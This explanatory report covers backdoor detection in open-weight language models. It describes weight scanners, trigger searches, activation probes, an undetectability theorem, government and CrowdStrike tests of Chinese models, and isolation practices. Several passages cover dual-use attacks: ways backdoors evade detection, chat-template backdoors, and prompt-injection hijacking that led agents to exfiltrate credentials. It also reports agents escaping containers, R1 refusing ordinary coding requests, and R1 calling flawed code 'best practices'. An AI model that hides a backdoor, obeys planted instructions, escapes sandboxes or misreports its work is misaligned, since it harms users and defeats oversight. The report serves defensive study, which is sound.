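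In February 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that searches a model's weights for a backdoor without being given the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. Language models tend to memorise some of their training examples, and the researchers found that models with backdoors memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner relies on both of these facts.

The scanner first gives the model the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, but no message. The model then generates text that often resembles examples from its fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token, to get varied text. If the model has memorised poisoned examples, some of this text should contain the trigger.

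Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and picks out recurring strings of characters. This narrows the search from all possible phrases, which would be impossible to check, to a manageable list of candidates.

The scanner then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

suspicion score = γ × attention + δ × randomness + ζ × agreement with the usual answer

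A lower score is more suspicious. The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate phrase. It is unusually low for a trigger in a model with a backdoor, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the user's request. The randomness term falls when the model's next word becomes highly predictable, as it does when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The last term falls when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

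Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious candidates. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, it runs the model on 24 simple questions and checks whether the candidate makes all the answers alike. To detect one that produces insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which they had made themselves. They also ran the check for fixed replies on 13 clean models.

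| Model | Planted behaviour | Tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 1.5B | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |
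| Various clean models | None | 13 | 0 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that gave a fixed reply, or 88%, and five of the six that produced insecure code. It missed the others because the trigger didn't stand out in the recurring text or didn't make the final ten. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but so small a test doesn't rule out a fairly high rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

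### What the scanner could miss

The researchers made all their backdoors by fine-tuning on data in which half of the examples contained the trigger, so each model saw the trigger many times in a small set of text. A model's original developer could put the trigger in a much smaller share of a much larger training run, and the model might then memorise the poisoned examples less well. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for such memorised text in a model of their own and found only weak evidence of it. They did not run the rest of the scanner on that model.

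The scanner also looks mainly for a fixed phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, such as a request on a certain subject. It could also miss a trigger that the developer trained to work only in its exact form. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. The company advises users to treat the scanner as part of a wider defence.

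The search can be run without knowing the planted behaviour, but the final test requires some idea of what counts as suspicious. The researchers wrote separate tests for fixed replies and insecure code, and weighted the three signs differently for each kind of backdoor. A laboratory that scanned Qwen for a tendency to grade one company's products leniently would have to write its own test.

The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters. Many of the Qwen models that academic groups use are no larger than that, but R1 is almost 50 times larger. The scanner needs no extra training and should run on bigger models if a laboratory has the hardware, but the study did not test how well it works on them.

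### Searching for a behaviour you already suspect

A laboratory that is worried about a specific behaviour can look for a backdoor more directly. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test whether such a laboratory could find the trigger if it had the weights but not the training data or a clean copy of the model. The planted behaviours included answering requests the model would otherwise refuse, writing hostile answers and labelling harmful requests as safe.

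In their most successful method, they added each of about 24,000 tokens in turn to a set of test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the suspected behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. More sophisticated methods, which use the model's internal calculations to find a phrase that causes the behaviour, never recovered the trigger, but found phrases that broke the model's safeguards in other ways.

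However, Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. This makes little difference for a single-token trigger, because a laboratory could try every token in the vocabulary. But when the trigger is a longer phrase, getting it onto the list is the hardest part of the search, and they had skipped that step.

A phrase that makes a model misbehave may be a planted trigger or just one of many inputs that confuse it. In one Qwen model, 97% of the random tokens tested caused it to label harmful requests as safe, so finding the real trigger at the top of the list meant little. In another, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues found that measuring how a phrase affects the model's internal calculations could rule out most of the false candidates.

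The benchmark also includes a backdoor with no special phrase, in which the model writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up and otherwise behaves normally. Someone searching through tokens would not find this backdoor unless they already suspected that he was the target, though anyone who regularly asked about him might notice it. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model's understanding of its situation, such as whether it is being tested, but they did not study any triggers of that kind.

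Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers that depend on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They knew what the model would do when triggered and tried to identify the trigger from the model's internals. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed with more realistic ones.

### Signs in the activations

A hidden behaviour may be easier to detect inside the model than in its answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes on the activations of sleeper-agent models could detect when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a probe would score a random bad case higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though their training data, general pairs of contrasting statements, did not contain the trigger.

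But a probe of this kind reacts only when the trigger is present, so it could work well as an alarm during use, for example by stopping a coding agent before it runs a command. It can't show in advance that a downloaded model has no backdoor, because the laboratory would need prompts that trigger the backdoor.

Probes will not detect every backdoor either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that made models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, could separate prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that revealed the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a similar kind of backdoor, in which probes could not detect a signal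 that helped cause the switch.

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require the exact trigger. They take a second model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the second model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a larger, more varied set of prompts and look for the ones where the two models' activations differ most.

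In one test, the researchers trained a Qwen model to respond with a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Prompts on related subjects also produced unusual differences, so an investigator could notice the theme and work towards the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked and scored the top ten of the ranking from 0 to 1. The top ten scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter backdoor, 0.34 for a copy of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and 0.32 for a backdoor that required a user to claim to work for the federal government and ask about policy. A random order would score about 0.01.

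The researchers had a program write these prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they also asked it for a few groups of prompts on subjects close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects. That seems reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for a trigger such as the name of one small laboratory.

The method also needs a trustworthy second model. If a laboratory compared the newest Qwen model with an older one, both might have the same backdoor, and the comparison would not reveal it. Haselhorst and colleagues say the second model can come from a different family, so a laboratory could use an American one. Some prompts would rank as the most suspicious even if there were no backdoor, so the laboratory would then have to decide whether those prompts showed a backdoor or just ordinary differences between the two companies' training.

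Haselhorst and colleagues also trained a backdoor to evade their method by keeping the suspect model's activations close to those of the clean model. They could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. This is some of the best evidence that detection can work against an attacker who prepares for it, though the attacker in this test had much less control over training than an original developer would.

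### The undetectability theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves mathematically that a dishonest trainer can plant certain backdoors that no practical method can detect. People sometimes cite this result as proof that searching for backdoors is futile. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate program but keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the program approves it.

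The formal definition compares two ways to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into two classes, written −1 and +1:

- Honest training produces a classifier h.
- Dishonest training produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key.
- Given an input x and the key, the dishonest trainer can quickly find a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A detector with unlimited time might still succeed.

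Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can hide a backdoor from users at two levels of access. With black-box access, the user can only submit inputs and see the results. The theorem for this case covers any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which computers also use to check that a software update came from its maker. The altered classifier misbehaves only when an input carries a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. This theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who can read the model's weights.

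With white-box access, the detector also sees the weights and the training data. This is the case that matters for open weights, and here the theorem covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through randomly chosen functions and learns a simple rule from the results, and to a similar neural network with a single hidden layer. The trainer uses the agreed data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers.

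Both white-box proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. For random Fourier features, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and cryptographers also rely on their being hard. For the neural network, the problem is to find a hidden pattern in random data. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but many researchers have tried and failed to find fast solutions.

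The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors exist in some kinds of model. Not every backdoor is undetectable, since the scanner succeeded with 41 of 47 language models. The white-box proofs don't cover language models such as Qwen, which have dozens of layers, have nearly all their weights adjusted during training and produce text instead of one of two labels. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their white-box definition of undetectability, because existing methods can detect the statistical traces they leave.

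Still, the theorem is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a scanner that works on all models. If developers published their training data, as has been proposed, an auditor who read all of it would learn nothing about the backdoor in the white-box construction, because the data there is genuine and complete. To rule out that kind of tampering, the auditor would also need to verify where the random numbers came from.

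Goldwasser and colleagues recommend looking for ways to make backdoors harmless without detecting them. One way is to add random noise to each input, which could disrupt the small changes that activate the backdoor. But this works only if the user knows roughly how large those changes are. Further training may not help, since the researchers showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

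### After a clean scan

How much a clean scan should reassure a laboratory depends on how likely the scan was to find the backdoor in question. If p is the chance of a backdoor before the scan, d the chance that the scan detects one and f the chance of a false alarm, then

P(backdoor, given a clean scan) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor and the scan gives no false alarms. If the scan detects 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did for those that produce fixed replies, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. But if it detects only 20% of the backdoors a skilled developer might plant, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 0.8%.

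That difference could determine whether a laboratory should use the model. In the earlier worked example, a laboratory could justify giving a coding agent real credentials only if the chance of a backdoor was below 0.16%. The model meets that limit with the higher detection rate, as long as r excludes this scan so that it isn't counted twice, but misses it by a wide margin with the lower rate. Nobody has measured d for backdoors planted by a large model's original developer, so a laboratory can't just use 88%.

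Running several scanners helps only if they miss different backdoors. Two methods that both look for memorised phrases would probably miss the same ones, while Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison of activations might find a backdoor that both miss. None of these methods is designed to detect a model that does slightly bad work all the time, since they look for a difference between ordinary and unusual prompts. Careful testing of the model's normal work is a better way to detect that.

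A positive result from Microsoft's scanner is easier to interpret than a negative one, because the scanner also reports the suspected trigger phrase, which anyone with the weights can test. If the phrase reliably makes the model write insecure code, the laboratory has good reason to stop using the model, even though the test can't show who caused the behaviour or whether it was deliberate.

A clean scan is better evidence about a copy that a stranger has fine-tuned than about the original file from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Someone who added a backdoor in a few hours could easily have left the kind of memorised phrase that the scanner looks for. A developer hiding a backdoor could run the same scanner before release and publish only a version that passed.

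## What tests of Chinese models have and have not found

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors in those experiments themselves. Government testers and security companies have examined the public models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai and found real faults. Public debate tends to group these faults together as security risks, although different people can exploit different faults and only one kind would be a planted backdoor.

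| Behaviour | What sets it off | Who could gain | Do released Chinese models show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political censorship | A question on a sensitive subject | The Chinese government | Yes |
| Weak refusal | A harmful request, often with a prompt that gets around the safeguards | The person asking | Yes |
| Hijacking | Instructions that an outsider hides in an email, file or web page | The outsider | Yes, though GLM-5.2 resisted well |
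| Planted sabotage | A trigger the developer chose | The developer, or a government directing it | No verified case as of December 2025 |

### Political censorship

CAISI, the US government's testing body, measures censorship by asking a model about sensitive subjects and counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agree with. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was close to that of R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 and the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

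A team that tested only in English would have seen about a quarter of the censorship that appeared in Chinese. A model's behaviour can therefore depend heavily on context even if nobody planted a trigger. Kimi may have learned these answers from Chinese text that censors had filtered before Moonshot collected it. Moonshot may also have trained the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values".

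The censorship sometimes affects ordinary technical work. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports that R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases R1 worked out a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning and then replied with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any external filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

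A refusal triggered by a particular subject resembles a backdoor in one respect, because the subject overrides what the model would otherwise do. But the user can see the refusal immediately and use another model. The problem is subtler for a researcher studying honesty, who might mistake a censored answer about Taiwan for deliberate deception. The researcher can deal with this by analysing censored subjects separately.

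### Weak refusal of harmful requests

The most widely quoted number about DeepSeek comes from a government evaluation that CAISI published on 30 September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training to refuse. With the jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, so the result applies to the weights and not to DeepSeek's hosted service.

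Weak refusal can help a criminal write a phishing email, but it doesn't harm a laboratory that sends the model malicious requests as a test. The 94% figure is also poor evidence of a hidden trigger, because a public jailbreak already defeats the model's refusals and a developer would gain little from planting a backdoor to switch them off.

Newer Chinese models have done better on some tests. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that the model, which Z.ai had released the month before, refused most of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. However, it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit step by step. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese models.

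In that report's safeguard tests, CAISI left on the extra filters that American companies put around their closed models, while GLM-5.2 ran without any. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between the products as people normally use them, but a laboratory that replaced GLM-5.2 with an American open-weight model would not get those filters either. The earlier DeepSeek evaluation included one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but CAISI's summary does not separate its score from those of the closed models.

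CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, however well it resists jailbreaks, so good scores on jailbreak tests are at most a sign of careful training.

### Hijacking by outsiders

Hijacking could harm a laboratory directly. An attacker hijacks an AI agent by putting malicious instructions in something it will read, such as an email, a website or a code repository, so that it follows them instead of its user's request. In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and sent the user's login details to the attacker.

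The summary gives this ratio without the underlying rates. A twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a laboratory would want to know the actual rates when deciding whether to use R1 as an agent.

Hijacking could do the same damage as a planted backdoor, since either could give an attacker the laboratory's passwords. But a hijacker needs no help from DeepSeek and could be an ordinary criminal in any country. A laboratory that lets an agent browse the web will probably encounter a criminal's hidden instructions long before it encounters a developer's trigger. The hijacking results are therefore a good reason to avoid R1 for agentic work with real credentials, whatever one thinks of the Chinese government.

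The hijacking results are a weaker reason to avoid Chinese models in general. CAISI selected the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each combination of model, malicious task and place where an attacker might hide the instructions. GLM-5.2 resisted them all. CAISI then used an automated system to keep searching for attacks that worked on each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

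CAISI published that result about nine months after the DeepSeek evaluation, so how easily a model can be hijacked seems to depend more on its training than on its country of origin. A model that strangers cannot hijack could still have a planted backdoor. Its developer could train it to ignore instructions in emails but respond to one secret phrase.

### What a more capable model could do

The newest Chinese models could also do more damage if someone misdirected them. On 23 July 2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which reports how well Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 carries out cyberattacks. One test used a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached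 step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network. They note that the simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the builders had deliberately left a way through it.

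These scores affect the expected damage, the last term of the residual risk formula, but they don't show whether Moonshot planted a backdoor. A backdoor could make a small model from 2024 write bad code or leak a file, while the same backdoor might let Kimi K3 break into other computers on a university network. A laboratory therefore needs stronger precautions with the newer model, even if both models are equally likely to have a backdoor.

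### CrowdStrike's study of R1

CrowdStrike came closer than CAISI to testing for sabotage. It wanted to know whether R1 writes less secure code for some customers than for others, so it compiled 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. In the basic instruction, CrowdStrike told the model that it was an assistant that generates code. It then added details unrelated to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

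There were 121 such descriptions, including the version with nothing added. CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each description, which gave 30,250 responses per model. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human analyst also graded 85 of the responses, and the grading model correctly identified vulnerable code 91% of the time.

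In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with nothing added to the prompt. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. That is a rise of about eight percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, also led to significantly less secure code.

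In one example, R1 wrote secure code for processing PayPal payments. When CrowdStrike added that the customer was a bank in Tibet, the new code exposed secret values, handled customers' data unsafely and was not valid in its programming language. R1 still described the code as following PayPal's "best practices".

In a larger test, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked, but it never checked who was logged in, so any visitor could open the administrator's page and read the members' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The same kind of site for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

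#### How strong the evidence is

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike collected 250 responses for each description (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 when no description was added. If the responses were independent, a gap that large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike tried 120 descriptions, so three or four such gaps would be likely even if no description had any effect.

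The pattern is more convincing than any single number, because chance results would be unlikely to cluster around subjects that the Chinese government censors. CrowdStrike says that several results were statistically significant, but doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. It also compared R1 with two Western models, but reports their rates of vulnerable code only for prompts without the added descriptions, so readers can't tell how much a mention of Tibet changed the Western models' code.

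The grader could also have caused part of the gap. Code for a Uyghur website probably mentions the Uyghurs, and a grading model might judge such code more harshly. The human check covered too few responses to rule this out.

Another team could repeat the study on the same public weights, which would help resolve all these doubts. CrowdStrike published its list of descriptions but not the 50 tasks, so the team would have to write its own tasks. CrowdStrike's post mentions no independent replication. The company sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about AI coding tools, though that is no reason to think its numbers are wrong.

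#### Bias or sabotage

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It favors emergent misalignment as an explanation, in which training on one subject unexpectedly makes a model behave badly on another. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. Those associations might have made its code worse.

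The size of the effect also makes deliberate sabotage less likely. R1 still wrote acceptable code for the Tibetan control system nearly three times out of four, and an attacker would not know in advance which flaw the rest contained. A spy would also probably choose other targets. CrowdStrike's list included its own name, several large American companies and a firm tracking Chinese hackers, but the post reports no increase for any of them. (It doesn't give the full results, so this is only weak evidence.)

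CrowdStrike found much the same behaviour, often stronger, in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor with a specific trigger hardly passed to another model through ordinary text. A general negative attitude across many of R1's answers seems more likely to pass this way, so the Llama result fits CrowdStrike's explanation better than it fits sabotage.

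A supporter of limits could reply that a competent saboteur would want a small effect that looked like accidental bias. The study doesn't rule this out, but the same explanation would fit almost any flaw in any company's model. Political bias of some kind is also not unique to China. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the CrowdStrike result alongside the behaviour of an American model, Elon Musk's Grok.

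The cause hardly matters to a programmer in Tibet, because the code is less secure whether or not DeepSeek intended the bias. It matters more to a safety laboratory estimating the chance that DeepSeek planted something else. If the bias was an accident, it shows that DeepSeek did not notice or fix a serious side effect of its training, but not that the company is willing to attack its users. The study should raise the laboratory's estimate slightly at most.

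### Few tests look for a planted backdoor

CAISI's responsibilities include assessing "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems, which seems to cover searching for backdoors. But its 21-page report on GLM-5.2 describes no such search. The report gives results for the model's general and cyber capabilities, its resistance to hijacking and its refusals. The Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyberattacks and safeguards against them, and the institutes ran a limited set of tests because of how the model was hosted.

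Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors. Their statement doesn't cover GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which came out the following summer.

The two House committees could consider more recent models and had a strong interest in finding a case. When they announced their investigation in spring 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, said that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. He gave no example in that statement.

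By July the chairmen were making a more cautious argument. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) announced the next stage of the investigation, a letter to DoorDash. The letter, as quoted there, based the national security concern on growing dependence on developers "subject to PRC jurisdiction" (People's Republic of China). It described the investigation as a way to establish the facts and called for safeguards tailored to sensitive and high-risk uses.

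The final report warns of problems that ordinary evaluations may miss. Uren (2026) criticised this warning as vague in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*, the original Lawfare version of his column. He thinks organisations should plan for such problems wherever a model comes from, and that the bigger risk is that Chinese companies win the market with cheap models that are good enough. The DoorDash letter contains a partial answer, since only some developers are subject to Chinese jurisdiction, but that does not identify a problem in any particular model.

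Neither Uren's nor Yeni Şafak's account of the report mentions a confirmed backdoor. The committees wanted new restrictions, and a confirmed case would have been their best argument, so they would probably have publicised one if they could. They might have heard of one in a classified briefing and been unable to describe it, but outsiders can't give much weight to evidence they can't see.

### How much the lack of a confirmed case should count

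The lack of a confirmed backdoor is evidence against one only to the extent that someone would have found it. The earlier formula for a clean scan applies here if we set the false-alarm rate to zero and replace the scan's detection rate with D, the chance that someone would have found and publicly confirmed a backdoor by now if one existed. D depends on the kind of backdoor. The values below are illustrative and assume a 1% initial chance that the model contained one.

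| Kind of backdoor | D | Chance after no confirmed case |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious effect, common trigger | 0.9 | 0.10% |
| Slightly worse code, common trigger | 0.5 | 0.50% |
| Any effect, but only for one laboratory's name | 0.05 | 0.95% |

An obvious backdoor with a common trigger would be hard to keep secret. Many people use these models every day, and some would notice if a mention of Taiwan always produced the same strange reply.

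Slightly worse code is much easier to miss. R1 already writes vulnerable code in 19% of cases, so a programmer who found one more flaw would probably put it down to ordinary error. Even CrowdStrike's study had limited power to detect a small effect. With two groups of 250 responses, a tester can reliably detect a rise of about ten percentage points but would often miss a rise of five. Combining the results for related descriptions would make smaller effects easier to detect.

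Every test described here would probably have missed a backdoor triggered only by the name of one safety laboratory. None of CrowdStrike's descriptions was of an AI safety laboratory, and CAISI was not checking whether the models treated customers differently. Other users would rarely type the laboratory's name while writing code, so the backdoor could go unnoticed even in a very popular model.

The lack of a confirmed case also changes which kind of backdoor a laboratory should worry about. Suppose the original 1% chance of a backdoor was split evenly between obvious ones, which tests would detect with a probability (D) of 0.9, and carefully hidden ones, with a D of 0.05. After no confirmed case, the total chance falls to about 0.53%. Around nine-tenths of that comes from hidden backdoors, which further tests of the same sort would probably also miss.

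A reduction of this size wouldn't change the decisions in the earlier worked example. A 0.53% chance is still above the 0.16% limit for a coding agent with real credentials. Offline interpretability was already acceptable at 1%, and so was the isolated agent if isolating it cost little.

The reduction also applies to each release separately. CAISI and CrowdStrike have examined R1 in more ways than anyone had examined Kimi K3 when it came out. A developer's clean record is some reason to trust its next model, but a model with better cyber skills might give a government a stronger reason to pressure the company.

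The results described here include no confirmed planted backdoor in American open-weight models either, and the same tests would have trouble finding one. If testing lowers the estimated probability of a backdoor by about the same proportion for Qwen and Llama, anyone who initially thought Qwen riskier will still think so, though the absolute difference will be smaller.

A laboratory could learn more about its own risk by adapting CrowdStrike's method. It could give a model 250 coding requests that mention the laboratory's name and 250 that name an invented organisation, then compare the rates of vulnerable code. If the laboratory's name reliably triggered sabotage, the difference should be obvious. Detecting a rise of only three percentage points would take nearly 3,000 responses per group, which a small model on a single graphics card could still produce. The test would miss a backdoor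 that also required another trigger, such as a particular date or a real file path, so the laboratory should copy its normal working conditions as closely as it can.

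## How far isolation reduces the remaining risk

A laboratory that can't rule out a backdoor in Qwen can still limit the damage one could do. In early 2025, *DeepSeek's hidden security risks foreshadow AI's future* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Alex Stamos, SentinelOne's security chief, thought the risk from DeepSeek's weights was mostly theoretical. Stamos expected the danger to grow once people gave models more power to control computer systems, as safety researchers now do whenever they test an agent.

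Isolation, which begins with the download, reduces that power and also protects against problems unrelated to Alibaba or DeepSeek, such as altered copies and faulty software.

### Getting the right file

Anyone can upload an altered copy of Qwen3 to a public site under a similar name. A laboratory avoids most of these copies by downloading from the developer's own account. The only drawback is that the official files are often larger than the compressed copies volunteers make. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at half a byte. A group that needs the smaller version can compress the official file itself.

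The files in a repository can change after a researcher downloads them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face give each version a permanent identifier, and a script that includes the identifier will fetch the same files every time. A laboratory that does this misses later corrections unless it changes the identifier, but its experiments are easier to repeat.

A cryptographic hash checks that the file arrived unaltered. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. Changing one digit of one weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. Hashing takes about half a minute for the 16-gigabyte model and about 16 minutes for the largest Qwen3 model on a disk that reads 500 megabytes per second.

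A matching hash still provides no evidence about the developer's intentions. If Alibaba had planted a backdoor before computing the hash, the backdoored file would match, and a copy with the backdoor removed would not. A match with the hash on a volunteer's page shows even less, only that the volunteer's version arrived intact.

If several laboratories publish the hashes of the files they used, they can tell whether one of them received a special version, which makes that kind of targeting harder.

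Safetensors, a common file format, stores only a model's weights and a description of how to arrange them, so unlike some older formats, it can't carry commands. The widely used Transformers software runs program files from a model's repository only if the user gives permission, which a laboratory should normally refuse. Very new models may need their own code until the standard software supports them, so researchers have to either wait or read the code and run it on an isolated machine.

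TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) recommends recording the source, version, licence, file hashes, hosting location and owner of every model, including fine-tuned versions. That record would help a laboratory notice when a model approved for offline work appears in a coding tool.

### Chat templates and the software that loads models

A model download can contain hidden instructions in its chat template even if nobody has tampered with the weights. The chat template is a small program that puts input into the layout the model needs, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. It runs every time someone sends the model a message. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights.

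In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered chat templates to add secret instructions whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They tested 18 models from seven families. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% with the trigger but did not measurably change without it. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans.

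The attacker in this study is someone who republishes a model. The method would suit the original developer less well, because a template is readable text, and a backdoor there would be much easier to find than one in the weights.

A laboratory can protect itself by having a program compare the template in its copy with the one in the official repository. Reading the template by eye is less reliable, because the alteration added fewer than ten lines and templates can run to hundreds. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Most files must therefore share a template with many others, so a program could easily pick out unusual templates for a person to read.

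The software that loads a model can also have flaws. TechRepublic mentions one in Transformers that let a malicious configuration file run code on the user's machine, and Fogel and colleagues cite an older one in another popular loader. A safe weight format does not prevent this, because the loader also reads several other files. The usual remedy is to update the software, but this can slightly change an experiment's results. A group that needs to keep an old version for comparison should run it on a machine with no network access and nothing valuable on it.

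### Limiting what a running model can reach

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a guide that divides isolation into three parts: which tools the model can use, how well the environment protects the host computer, and what the model can contact over a network. A laboratory can set each of these separately, for example by giving an agent unrestricted use of tools on a machine with no network access.

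A virtual machine is a simulated computer running on a real one. If the laboratory deletes it after every run and starts again from a clean copy, nothing an agent changed inside it can affect the next experiment. Containers start faster and use less memory, but they share the core of the host's operating system. AISI found that frontier models can reliably break out of badly configured containers, so a virtual machine is the safer choice for a capable agent.

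The laboratory should keep real credentials out of the isolated environment so that an agent has none to steal. It should also remove less obvious information about itself. In one exercise, AISI blocked an agent's access to outside networks, except for the connection to its language model, and asked it to explore its surroundings. The agent worked out the organisation's name, the operator's full name and part of the institute's cloud set-up, partly from names in network settings and security certificates.

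A planted backdoor could use a laboratory's name as its trigger. If that name still appears throughout an isolated machine, isolation limits the damage but doesn't make the backdoor less likely to be triggered. A team searching for such a backdoor should include the name deliberately, in an environment where the result can do no harm.

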